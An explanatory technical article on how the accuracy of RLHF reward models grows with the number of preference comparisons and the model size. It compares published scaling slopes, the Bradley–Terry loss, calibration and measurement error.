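# How reward-model accuracy grows with preference data and model size

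## What a reward model learns and what its accuracy measures

A reward model is a language model trained to predict which of two responses to a prompt people will prefer. It learns from comparisons, also called preference labels, each of which records one person's choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt. The trained model scores any response, and developers use the score as a stand-in for human judgement. The score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. It can also be used in best-of-n sampling, where a system draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

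Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. They can try to raise accuracy by buying more comparisons or by starting from a larger language model, and how much each adds matters because labels are expensive. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) released about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, and its training set took "thousands of labeler hours". In 2024, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* still found no consensus on how large a preference dataset should be.

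The same curves bear on a dispute over whether human preferences are easy for a capable model to learn. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took the view that behaving in an aligned way is "just another capability" and that larger models learn new skills from fewer examples. If so, a large model should reach high accuracy after few comparisons. A sceptic can reply that the model learns something narrow. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described their system, InstructGPT, as matching the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values. A steep accuracy curve would show that a model can predict the labellers' choices from few comparisons, but not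 whether those choices track what people want.

### From a judgement to a training pair

Stiennon and colleagues collected summaries of a Reddit post from several models and from the original poster, and asked contractors to pick the best. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with an assistant. At each turn, the worker saw two responses, chose the more helpful one and continued from there. In a separate set of conversations, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36.

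The differences between these procedures matter when plotting accuracy against the number of comparisons. Pairs from a ranking of K responses overlap, since each response appears in K − 1 of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all such pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt together as a single batch element. Their 33,000 training prompts would yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, but far fewer independent judgements.

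Datasets also differ in how they treat close calls. In *WebGPT*, a project on answering questions with the help of a web browser, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) let labellers call two answers equally good and trained on these ties as 50% labels. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which the worker had expressed only the weakest available preference. Dropping these comparisons probably makes the test set easier, because it removes pairs that people found hard to separate. Accuracy therefore depends on the test set as well as the model, and 72% on one dataset may be a better result than 75% on another.

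### The Bradley–Terry model and the loss

An ordinary language model ends in a layer that gives a probability to every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a linear layer, called the scalar head, that maps the model's internal state at the last token of the response to a single number. Stiennon and colleagues set the head's initial weights randomly and took all the other weights from a model they had already fine-tuned to write summaries. Training on comparisons therefore only has to teach the model how to turn its existing knowledge of language into a score.

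The labels concern pairs, though, while the head scores one response at a time. The Bradley–Terry model connects the two. It is an assumption about how scores produce choices: if responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that 69% of judgements will favour A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%.

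Training adjusts the weights to make the observed choices probable. For each comparison the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the labeller picked A in the example, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller picked B, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training shifts the score difference in proportion to the probability the model gave to the option the labeller did not pick, so a surprising choice of B shifts it more (0.69) than an expected choice of A (0.31). If 100 people judged this pair and 69 picked A and 31 picked B, the shifts in the two directions would cancel and the difference would settle at 0.8. A model trained only on binary choices can therefore learn how strongly people lean towards one option.

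The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Raw scores from two different reward models are therefore not comparable. After training, Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point so that the human-written reference summaries had a mean score of 0.

Scoring every response on a single scale also makes the strong assumption that preferences follow a consistent order and that the gaps between scores add up. If A scores 2 points above B and B scores 2 points above C, people should prefer A to B 88% of the time, and B to C equally often. A then scores 4 points above C, so people should prefer A to C 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues doubted that real preferences add up like this and expected the true gap between A and C to be smaller.

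### Accuracy, loss and calibration

Accuracy depends only on which of the two scores is higher. In the example, the model is correct if the labeller picked A and wrong if the labeller picked B, whether the scores differ by 0.01 or 10. A model that guesses at random gets 50%.

That makes accuracy easy to read, but accuracy doesn't measure how confident the prediction is. If a second reward model's scores are three times those of the first, it ranks every pair the same way and has the same accuracy on any test set. For the worked pair, its score difference is 2.4 and its predicted preference for A is 92%. If 69% of people choose A, the average loss on this pair is 0.62 for the first model and 0.83 for the second. The second model ranks the pair correctly, but its loss is higher than the 0.69 it would get by answering 50% every time.

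The two models differ in calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all pairs where a calibrated model gives one response a 69% chance of being preferred, people choose that response 69% of the time. Bai and colleagues tested this by grouping held-out pairs by score difference and plotting each group's accuracy against the logistic curve. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve closely, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident. The researchers cared about calibration because reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores as well as their order. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found a strong but imperfect correlation between reward models' calibration and their benchmark accuracy.

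Test loss and accuracy can therefore follow different trends. Loss can fall because a model has become better calibrated, with no change in its rankings, and it can rise from overconfidence while accuracy holds steady. Some of the largest scaling experiments report loss. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained reward models on 15 million pairs built from forum votes and plotted its scaling curves in test loss, so those curves don't show whether accuracy improved.

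### Log-linear growth and the gain per doubling

The simplest description of how accuracy grows is log-linear:

accuracy = a + b·log(D) + c·log(P),

where D is the number of comparisons, P is the number of parameters in the reward model, and a, b and c are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Doubling D adds b·log(2D) − b·log(D), which is b·log 2 whatever D was to begin with. With natural logarithms log 2 is 0.693, so the gain per doubling is 0.693 times the coefficient.

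Converting a data coefficient to percentage points per doubling requires knowing the base of the logarithm. Bai and colleagues fitted a coefficient of 0.015 without stating the base. This coefficient equals 1.04 points per doubling if the logarithm is natural, or 0.45 points if the base is ten.

If accuracy rises by a constant amount with each doubling of the data, each additional point requires more labels than the last. Suppose a doubling adds one point. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons takes 10,000 new labels, while going from 640,000 to 1.28 million takes 640,000. Gaining four points takes sixteen times the data. Doubling the parameters adds as much accuracy as c/b doublings of the comparisons. Bai and colleagues posed the practical question as a choice between collecting a larger dataset and training larger models.

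The formula has no term in which D and P interact, so it implies that doubling the number of labels helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. It also has no upper limit, so it gives an accuracy above 100% for a large enough D. The real limit is well below 100% because people who judge the same pair often disagree, so the formula can describe only part of the curve at best.

### Reading data scaling off one training run

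The direct way to measure the effect of D is to train a separate reward model at each of several dataset sizes. Stiennon and colleagues did roughly this, training reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons.

A single training run can estimate accuracy at many dataset sizes, which takes less compute than training a separate model for each size. The run must go through the data only once, without repeating any comparison. After 20,000 comparisons, the model has then been trained on exactly 20,000 distinct labels, so its accuracy estimates what a dataset of 20,000 would have given. Testing the model at intervals produces a curve of accuracy against dataset size. Bai and colleagues read their data scaling in this way, noting that they trained for one epoch (one pass) at a fixed learning rate. A second pass would break the estimate because the amount of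 training would grow while the number of labels would not. The data should also be in random order, since otherwise the later part of the curve mixes the effect of more labels with the effect of different ones.

The main weakness of this shortcut involves the learning rate, which sets the size of the step that each update takes. Many training runs lower it along a cosine curve that reaches its minimum at the planned end, and much of the improvement arrives as the rate falls, so a checkpoint taken halfway has had little of that benefit. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that, in language-model pretraining, the best result at every length tried came from a run whose schedule ended at that length. Checkpoints from longer runs understated what the same amount of data could achieve. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) also describes this path dependence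 as a complication for scaling studies generally. On a reward model's learning curve, it would probably lower the early points relative to the last one and so exaggerate the gain from the final doubling.

Bai and colleagues sensibly used a fixed learning rate, which treats all the points on the curve alike. But because the rate never decays, the whole curve probably sits below what models trained with a decay would reach. If the shortfall is about the same at every point, the measured gain per doubling is still right, but the shortfall may vary. The pretraining experiments suggest holding the rate constant and, at each data size being compared, branching off a short run in which the rate falls to zero. In those experiments, a decay over about 20% of the steps matched a full cosine schedule.

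Comparisons between model sizes have a related weakness, because the learning rate that suits a small model may not suit a large one. If researchers do not retune it for each size, part of the gap between two curves can come from tuning. Wang and colleagues used one learning rate and one batch size for all their models, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, though they tested alternatives. Bai and colleagues based each model's learning rate on the one used to pretrain it.

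A learning curve can also look more reliable than it is. Neighbouring points come from the same run and share nearly all their training data, so the curve can be smooth even if a second run, with the data in another order, would give a different curve.

### How finely a test set can measure accuracy

Measured accuracy is an estimate from a finite sample of pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error for answers scored as right or wrong as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the measured accuracy and n is the number of independent test items. At an accuracy near 72%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points on 1,000 pairs and 0.45 points on 10,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so a result of 72% on 1,000 pairs is compatible with a range of roughly 69% to 75%. Nakano and colleagues kept 5,500 comparisons for evaluation, a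 large test set for this kind of work, but the standard error is still 0.6 points.

When two models are tested on separate samples of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 2 points, twice the gain of about one point per doubling. For a one-point difference to equal two standard errors, each sample would need about 16,000 pairs. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, warns that even a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise.

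The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, but in preference data they often are not. Bai and colleagues collected about four comparisons per conversation. Their standard test split held about 7,000 comparisons, 5% of the total, which gives a standard error of 0.54 percentage points if all were independent. If the split kept conversations whole and the model always judged all four comparisons in a conversation correctly or all four incorrectly, the effective sample size would be about 1,750 and the standard error 1.07 points. The actual standard error is presumably between these two values. Miller found that accounting for this kind of clustering tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark and barely changed it on another.

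Testing both models on the same pairs recovers much of the lost precision. On most pairs, both models are right or both are wrong, so only the pairs on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If those make up 10% of pairs, split 5.5% to 4.5%, the better model leads by one point. The standard error of that lead is 1.0 point on 1,000 pairs instead of 2.0, and with about 4,000 pairs the lead is two standard errors from zero. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports still larger improvements from combining pairing with averaging over repeated predictions, but a reward model ordinarily gives the same response the same score every time, so averaging would help only across separate training runs. Few scaling experiments at the largest sizes could afford to repeat training, and the sampling error of the test set does not include the variation between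 runs.

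## Measured gains from doubling the labels or the parameters

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic published three experiments in which they varied both the number of comparisons and the size of the reward model. Across the three, doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.8. These differences matter when choosing between more comparisons and a larger model. Matching the gain from twice as many comparisons took a model 1.5 times larger in one experiment and about 23 times larger in another.

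### What the three groups trained and tested

In the earliest experiment, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 of their comparisons of Reddit post summaries. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose by about 1.1 points with each doubling of the training data and about 1.8 points with each doubling of model size. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data began to approach the accuracy of a single human labeller.

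The summarization team usually tried at least seven learning rates and trained three to ten copies of a model with different random seeds, because the order of the data and the starting weights of the scalar head both affected the result. It then kept the copy that did best on a development set. This raises accuracy slightly, but it shouldn't change the slopes much if every model size gets the same number of tries. The team also selected models using only labels given with enough confidence that it expected 80% agreement with its own judgement. If the scaling experiment used the same filtered labels for testing, both of its slopes are probably steeper than they would be on ordinary labels.

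Nakano and colleagues trained reward models of 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters to compare long answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each answer came with passages quoted from web pages. Labellers followed a procedure that included rating the trustworthiness of the sources and marking how well the passages supported each claim, although most of its steps were usually optional. A comparison took about ten minutes on average. The researchers trained the models on varying fractions of a set of about 16,000 comparisons. Doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 points, and doubling the parameters raised it by roughly 0.4 points, though the trends for model size were noisier.

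Both OpenAI teams reported their gains as percentages without specifying whether they meant percentage points or proportional increases. Percentage points are the natural reading. If the gains were proportional, a 1.1% rise from an accuracy of 70% would be only 0.8 points. That reading would shrink the data gain and the size gain by similar proportions, so it would hardly affect how the two compare.

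Anthropic's experiment covered the widest range of sizes. Bai and colleagues trained seven reward models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. Before training on human comparisons, every model went through preference pretraining on cheap preference data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Neither OpenAI team had such a stage. The main dataset, called "static", held about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons, with about 91,000 in the 95% training split. The researchers took the data trend from learning curves within single runs. On the most likely reading of their fitted formula, doubling the comparisons added about 1.0 point to helpfulness accuracy, and doubling the parameters added about 0.5.

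The table compares the three, with gains in percentage points. The last four rows are calculated from the reported slopes, assuming that each slope is constant.

| | Stiennon and colleagues | Nakano and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summaries of Reddit posts | Long answers with web references | Helpfulness in conversation |
| Model sizes | 160 million to 13 billion (seven) | 760 million to 175 billion (three) | 13 million to 52 billion (seven) |
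| Training comparisons | 8,000 to 64,000 | Fractions of about 16,000 | One pass through about 91,000 |
| Preference pretraining | No | No | Yes |
| Gain per doubling of labels | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Gain per doubling of parameters | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Gain over the whole range of sizes | 11.4 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| Gain from three doublings of labels | 3.3 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Growth in model size that matches twice the labels | 1.5 times | 23 times | 4.4 times |
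| Growth in labels that matches twice the model size | 3.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |

The total gain depends on the range tested as well as on the gain per doubling. In the summarization experiment, the largest model had 81 times as many parameters as the smallest (6.3 doublings), while the largest dataset was only eight times the smallest (three doublings). Over these ranges, model size accounts for about 11 points and data for about 3. Even if each doubling had added the same amount, model size would have shown about twice the gain. Model size therefore appears to matter far more than labels partly because of the ranges chosen.

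The two gains add up to almost 15 points between the smallest model on the least data and the largest model on the most. If the best model scored a little above 70%, the worst would have scored around 57%, not far above guessing. That score is believable for a 160-million-parameter model trained on 8,000 comparisons, so the slopes could hold across the whole range. It would also mean much of the measured gain from size came from models that could barely do the task.

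Later work on assistants also found that accuracy rose with more data and larger models, but it gave no slopes that could go into the table. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) trained reward models of different sizes on a growing set of comparisons that arrived in weekly batches. Larger models were more accurate with similar amounts of data, and accuracy had not levelled off by the last batch.

The larger of two reward models is not always the better one, though. *RM-R1* (2025) points to two open families of scalar reward models, InternLM2 and Skywork, in which the 7- or 8-billion-parameter model outperforms the 20- or 27-billion-parameter one. The developers may have changed more than the size between these releases, so the comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of parameters alone. *RM-R1*'s own models, which reason in text before they judge, improved more from training at 32 billion parameters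 than at 7 billion.

### Anthropic's formula for helpfulness

Bai and colleagues were the only group of the three to publish a formula covering both variables. For reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, they found that accuracy roughly follows

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

with P and D as before. The reference values in the denominators make the constant easy to interpret. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons has both logarithms equal to zero and a predicted accuracy of 72%. No such model was in the experiment, since the largest had 52 billion parameters.

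The researchers don't state the base of the logarithm, but it is very likely e, because they use "log" for the natural logarithm in an appendix on a different subject. There they convert between reward-model scores and Elo scores, which use a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. To turn an Elo score into a score for the logistic function, they multiply it by log 10 / 400, which they put at about 1/174. This matches the natural logarithm of 10, which is 2.303, whereas base ten would give 1/400.

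On that reading, doubling the labels raises accuracy by 1.04 percentage points and doubling the parameters raises it by 0.49 points (0.007 × 0.693), a ratio of 15 to 7.

With 80,000 comparisons, the formula predicts 65.7% accuracy for the 13-million-parameter model and 71.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one. Cutting the larger model's data to 10,000 comparisons, which is three halvings, lowers its predicted accuracy by 3.1 points to 68.4%. So the largest model with an eighth of the labels should still beat the smallest model with all of them by almost 3 points.

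By the formula, the 52-billion-parameter model should need only about 1,700 comparisons to match the smallest model trained on 80,000. Parameters would therefore replace labels slowly, with 4,000 times more parameters reducing the labels needed by a factor of 48. The estimate fits the researchers' view that large models learn preferences from few examples, but it is doubtful that the formula still holds for so small a dataset.

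The precision of the coefficients is hard to judge because Bai and colleagues offered the formula as a rough fit, without error bars. A 5% test split of the helpfulness data holds about 4,800 comparisons, so a single accuracy near 72% has a standard error of at least 0.65 points. Over twelve doublings of model size, that much noise barely changes the slope. Rounding matters more, since a coefficient printed as 0.007 could be anything from 0.0065 to 0.0075, or 7% either way.

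### Where the formula failed

The formula applies only to the helpfulness data. When Bai and colleagues trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the trends were still roughly log-linear but less consistent than on either kind of data alone. They attributed this to the harmlessness data coming from a different distribution.

The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons also conflict. In a helpfulness conversation the better response is usually the one that does what the user asked, while in a harmlessness conversation it is often the one that refuses. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. A model trained on the mixture therefore has to distinguish the two kinds of conversation to judge responses well, and larger models did this better. To test this, the researchers varied the weight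 of the harmlessness comparisons in the loss. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model and by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model.

That result is a problem for any formula that includes only P and D, because accuracy on mixed data also depends on the proportions of the mixture, more so for small models than for large ones. Some of the apparent gain from size therefore comes from handling two conflicting tasks better, and a developer could also get that gain by training two separate reward models. Meta's team did this for *Llama 2*, training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

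The other, more puzzling exception came when Bai and colleagues trained their reward models on OpenAI's summarization comparisons. The curves looked quite different from those for helpfulness, and behaviour changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. The researchers called this "a sort of discontinuity" and gave no formula, because a smooth function of P would have missed it.

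They guessed that the cause was the size of the model that wrote the summaries, which they gave as 6 billion parameters. A smaller reward model might be unable to distinguish that model's better summaries from its worse ones. The guess is reasonable, but nobody tested it, and its premise is only partly right. Stiennon and colleagues also included summaries by the original posters, and they ran their human-feedback experiments with summary-writing models of both 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. If the size of the summary-writing model set the threshold, comparisons between the smaller model's summaries should show the change at a smaller reward model. Splitting the test set by source would be an easy way to check.

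This exception is also relevant to OpenAI's result, because the data are the same. Stiennon and colleagues summarized their seven models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, with a single slope of 1.8 points per doubling. That range starts just below the region where Anthropic's models changed and ends just above it. If OpenAI's models changed in the same place, the slope of 1.8 averages a steep stretch with flatter ones, and it would be a poor estimate of the gain per doubling from 13 billion parameters to 100 billion. Whether OpenAI's models changed there is conjecture. The two labs prepared their models differently, and OpenAI's had learned to write summaries before they became reward models.

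### The exchange rate between labels and parameters

The two slopes together give an exchange rate, the factor by which the model must grow to gain as much accuracy as doubling the labels would add. Divide the gain per doubling of labels by the gain per doubling of parameters to get the number of doublings of model size required, then raise 2 to that power:

growth in model size = 2^(gain per doubling of labels / gain per doubling of parameters).

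For the summarization experiment, the ratio is 1.1 / 1.8, or 0.61, and 2^0.61 is 1.5. For Anthropic's helpfulness formula, it is 15/7, or 2.14, and 2^2.14 is 4.4. For the web-browsing experiment, it is 1.8 / 0.4, or 4.5, and 2^4.5 is 23. The base of Anthropic's logarithm cancels out, so the result is 4.4 whichever base the formula uses.

The three rates lead to different decisions for actual models. A summarization team with a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model could gain as much accuracy by moving to about 10 billion parameters as by doubling its labels. An assistant team starting from 13 billion parameters would need about 57 billion to do the same, slightly more than the largest model Anthropic trained. A web-browsing team also starting from 13 billion would need almost 300 billion, well beyond the largest model OpenAI had in that experiment. The web-browsing team could instead collect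 another 16,000 comparisons, which at ten minutes each would take about 2,700 hours and surely cost less.

A developer pays for labels once and can reuse them to train the next reward model, but pays more for a larger reward model every time it scores a response. Reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling can require millions of scores. A full comparison would include labelers' wages and the price of computation over the life of the reward model, and none of the three groups attempted one.

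The figure of 23 is much less reliable than the figure of 1.5, because the ratio of slopes is an exponent and a small error in its small denominator changes the result a lot. If Nakano and colleagues rounded their slopes to one decimal place, rounding alone could put the figure anywhere from about 15 to about 39. Sampling error widens the range further. If all 5,500 of their evaluation comparisons went into the test, the standard error is 0.6 points for each accuracy and up to 0.9 points for the difference between the smallest and largest models. Those two models are 7.8 doublings apart, so the standard error of the size slope is up to 0.11 points per doubling, and the slope could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6. With the data slope held at 1.8, the exchange rate would then lie between 8 and 512. It's safer to conclude that replacing a doubling of labels required a much larger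 model than to quote a number.

Because of rounding, the summarization rate could be anywhere from about 1.5 to only 1.6, and Anthropic's could be anywhere from 3.8 to 5.2. Whatever the exact values, the summarization experiment favours larger models and the other two experiments favour more labels.

A single exchange rate would also require labels to help every size of model equally, but there is evidence that small models gain more in some cases and large models in others. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) studied reward models that adapt to individual users and found that larger models generally did better, but that the differences between sizes shrank as the training set grew. It measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which scores how well a model ranks good above bad and is 0.5 for guessing. Small models gained more from extra labels than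 large ones did, so a developer with a lot of data would get little from a larger model in that setting.

*AceMath* (2024) found the opposite on difficult material. Its experiments covered mathematics reward models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all from one family of base models and trained for one pass over the data. On simple word problems, every size improved steadily as training went on. On test sets that need college-level knowledge, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters barely improved however much data they had, while those with 14 and 32 billion improved. In such a case, no number of extra labels can make up for having too few parameters. Judging mathematics differs from predicting human taste because an answer can be plainly wrong, but much of what people reward in an assistant also depends on being right.

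### Why the experiments disagree

The three studies disagree less than their exchange rates between labels and parameters suggest. Doubling the labels added nearly the same amount in Stiennon and colleagues (1.1 points) and Bai and colleagues (1.0), though one group tested on summaries and the other on conversations. Doubling the parameters added nearly the same amount in Bai and colleagues (0.5 points) and Nakano and colleagues (0.4). The outliers are the gains of 1.8 points per doubling of parameters in summarization and 1.8 points per doubling of labels in web browsing.

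The high value of labels in web browsing may be partly noise. Suppose the fractions of the training set covered three doublings, from 2,000 comparisons to 16,000. The test-set standard error of up to 0.9 points on a difference in accuracy would then be up to 0.3 points per doubling, and the 1.8-point gain in web browsing would be a little over two standard errors above the 1.1-point gain in summarization. Variation between training runs would weaken the evidence further, while averaging the trend over three model sizes would strengthen it. The higher value of size in summarization isn't open to the same doubt. If doubling the parameters had also been worth 1.8 points in web browsing, the 175-billion-parameter model would have beaten the 760-million-parameter one by 14 points, but the reported slope implies a lead of about 3.

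Random errors in the test labels move every model's measured accuracy towards 50%, which shrinks the gain from labels and the gain from size by the same factor. The web-browsing experiment has the highest gain from labels and the lowest from size, so noisy test labels can't account for the pattern.

Neither preference pretraining nor the family of base model can be the main reason that gains from size differ so much between studies, though either might shift the slopes a little. Anthropic's models had preference pretraining and gained little from size, which would make sense if the pretraining had already made up for part of the small models' disadvantage. But the web-browsing models had no preference pretraining and gained equally little. The results for size from the two OpenAI teams are the furthest apart, even though both teams started from models of the GPT-3 type that they had fine-tuned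 on human-written examples of the task.

Tuning doesn't explain the difference either. Nakano and colleagues put less effort into tuning their two smaller models than their largest one. Poorly tuned small models make size look more valuable than it is, so better tuning would probably have pushed the slope for size below 0.4, further from the summarization result. They also trained the largest model with a smaller learning-rate multiplier and a smaller batch. If those choices hurt its accuracy, the measured slope would be too low instead.

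The difference in model sizes can explain some of the gap, but not all of it. The smallest model had 160 million parameters in the summarization experiment and 760 million in the web-browsing experiment, so the web-browsing experiment might have missed a steep climb among small models. But the two ranges overlap between 760 million and 13 billion. At 1.8 points per doubling, web-browsing accuracy should have risen 7.4 points over that stretch alone, more than twice its gain over the full range to 175 billion. A shallow slope also fitted Anthropic's helpfulness models, which went down to 13 million parameters.

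The remaining possible cause is the task and its data, for which Bai and colleagues provide something close to a controlled comparison. They trained models of the same sizes, with the same preference pretraining, on both helpfulness conversations and OpenAI's summaries. The trend with model size was smooth and shallow on the helpfulness data, but there was a sharp change on the summaries. Since only the preference data differed, something about it must explain the different patterns. This is the only proposed cause with direct evidence.

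Why model size mattered for the summaries remains conjecture. One possibility is that judging a summary requires close reading of the post, which small language models can't do and can't learn from any number of labels at this scale. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on human-written summaries in which someone had swapped the roles of the people involved. The 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the original 92.9% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 97.2%, so the larger model made fewer than half as many mistakes on a test of comprehension. The mathematics results in *AceMath* also fit this explanation. But checking whether a web passage supports a claim requires close reading too, and size added little there. Perhaps labellers of long answers relied on features that a small model can detect, such as whether an answer had any supporting quotations, but no one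 has checked.

The explanations for why labels were so valuable in web browsing are even weaker. One is that its dataset was the smallest, and the first few thousand comparisons may improve accuracy more than later ones. A related measurement suggests that this effect is modest. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, a fixed 70-billion-parameter model that stood in for human annotators. The reward a system gained by optimising against the trained models grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under that rule, each doubling adds slightly less than the last. Going from 40,000 to 80,000 comparisons would add 8% less than going from 8,000 to 16,000. If gains in accuracy shrink as slowly, dataset size explains very little of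 the difference between 1.8 and 1.0.

Better labels could well also increase the gain per doubling. Web-browsing labellers spent about ten minutes on each comparison, while Anthropic's crowdworkers picked a response at every turn of a conversation, and the researchers checked the crowdworkers' writing rather than their choices. In an extreme case, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve its initial reward model, while adding curated pairs kept helping. But the summarization team also trained its labellers closely and monitored their agreement, and its gain of 1.1 points was almost the same as Anthropic's.

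Accuracy is a coarse measure for finding a trend with model size, which is part of the difficulty. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes POLAR, a reward model pretrained to tell apart the outputs of different language models, and plots validation loss instead. The loss fell smoothly as a power law in the number of parameters, and the fitted curve explained 98.9% of the variation. Loss can improve without any change in rankings, so a smooth loss curve is compatible with the uneven accuracy trends that Nakano and colleagues saw.

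## Whether accuracy really grows with the logarithm of the data

Log-linear growth means that each doubling of the data adds the same number of percentage points. It can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't pass 100%. Bai and colleagues claimed only that the trends were roughly log-linear over the range they tested. A developer planning to buy labels needs to know when the gain per doubling starts to shrink, but most experiments with human labels cover so few doublings that quite different curves fit them about equally well.

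### Following the line to 80%

Anthropic's helpfulness formula gives 72% accuracy for a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons. To reach 80% by adding comparisons alone, the data term, 0.015 ln(D/80,000), must equal 0.08. The dataset must therefore grow by a factor of e^5.33, or about 207, to some 17 million comparisons. To reach 80% by increasing model size alone, ln(P/10^11) must be 11.4, which means about 92,000 times the parameters, or 9 quadrillion. Because the published coefficients are rounded, the first factor could be anywhere from 174 to 249 and the second from 43,000 to 220,000.

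Increasing both labels and parameters is less extreme, but accuracy still rises slowly. Ten times as many labels would add 3.5 percentage points and ten times as many parameters would add 1.6, bringing accuracy to 77.1%.

These figures show how much data further gains in accuracy would require even if log-linear growth continues. They are weak forecasts, because the researchers fitted the formula to a single pass through about 91,000 comparisons, and 17 million is more than seven doublings beyond that. Extrapolated further, the formula reaches 100% at about 10 trillion comparisons. It also gives 55% after a single comparison, which is somewhat plausible because preference pretraining could have lifted the models above chance before they saw any human comparisons, but nobody fitted the formula to datasets that small.

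### Why a bending curve can look straight

A simple model shows how much data it takes to see a bend. Suppose each pair of responses has a true difference in quality, and the reward model's predicted difference equals the true one plus an independent error. If the true differences and the errors both follow Gaussian distributions centred on zero, the predicted and true differences are jointly Gaussian with some correlation ρ. The reward model ranks a pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign, and the probability of that is

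accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π.

The formula can be understood geometrically by treating the two differences as arrows in a plane, with an angle of arccos(ρ) between them, and each pair of responses as an arrow pointing in a random direction. The signs of the differences disagree only when the random arrow falls in one of two wedges, each covering an angle of arccos(ρ) out of the full 2π. Accuracy is 50% with no correlation, when the angle is a quarter turn, and rises to 100% with perfect correlation, when the wedges vanish. This is accuracy against the true ordering, without labelling errors.

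If the variance of the error falls in proportion to 1/M, as it does when averaging independent measurements, then ρ² = M/(M + M0). Here M is the number of comparisons, and M0 is the number at which the variance of the error equals the variance of the true differences. Each column below has twice as much data as the one before it.

| Comparisons | M0/2 | M0 | 2M0 | 4M0 | 8M0 | 16M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
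| Accuracy (%) | 69.6 | 75.0 | 80.4 | 85.2 | 89.2 | 92.2 |
| Gain from the last doubling (points) | | 5.4 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

Over all five doublings, the curve clearly bends, since the last gain is little more than half the first. The first four columns span only three doublings, the same range as the 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, and the best straight line through those four accuracies is within 0.23 percentage points of each. That gap is smaller than the standard error of each accuracy, which is about 0.6 percentage points near 80% with 5,000 test pairs. Three doublings are therefore enough to establish that accuracy is rising and roughly how fast, but not the shape of the curve.

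The gains in this example are much larger than the 1.0 to 1.8 points that researchers measured, so real reward models must learn more slowly than averaging allows. Replacing M/M0 with its fourth root gives more realistic numbers. Starting again from 69.6%, accuracy rises by 1.32, 1.35 and 1.37 points over the next three doublings. That curve is bounded by 100%, but it bends very slightly upwards over this range.

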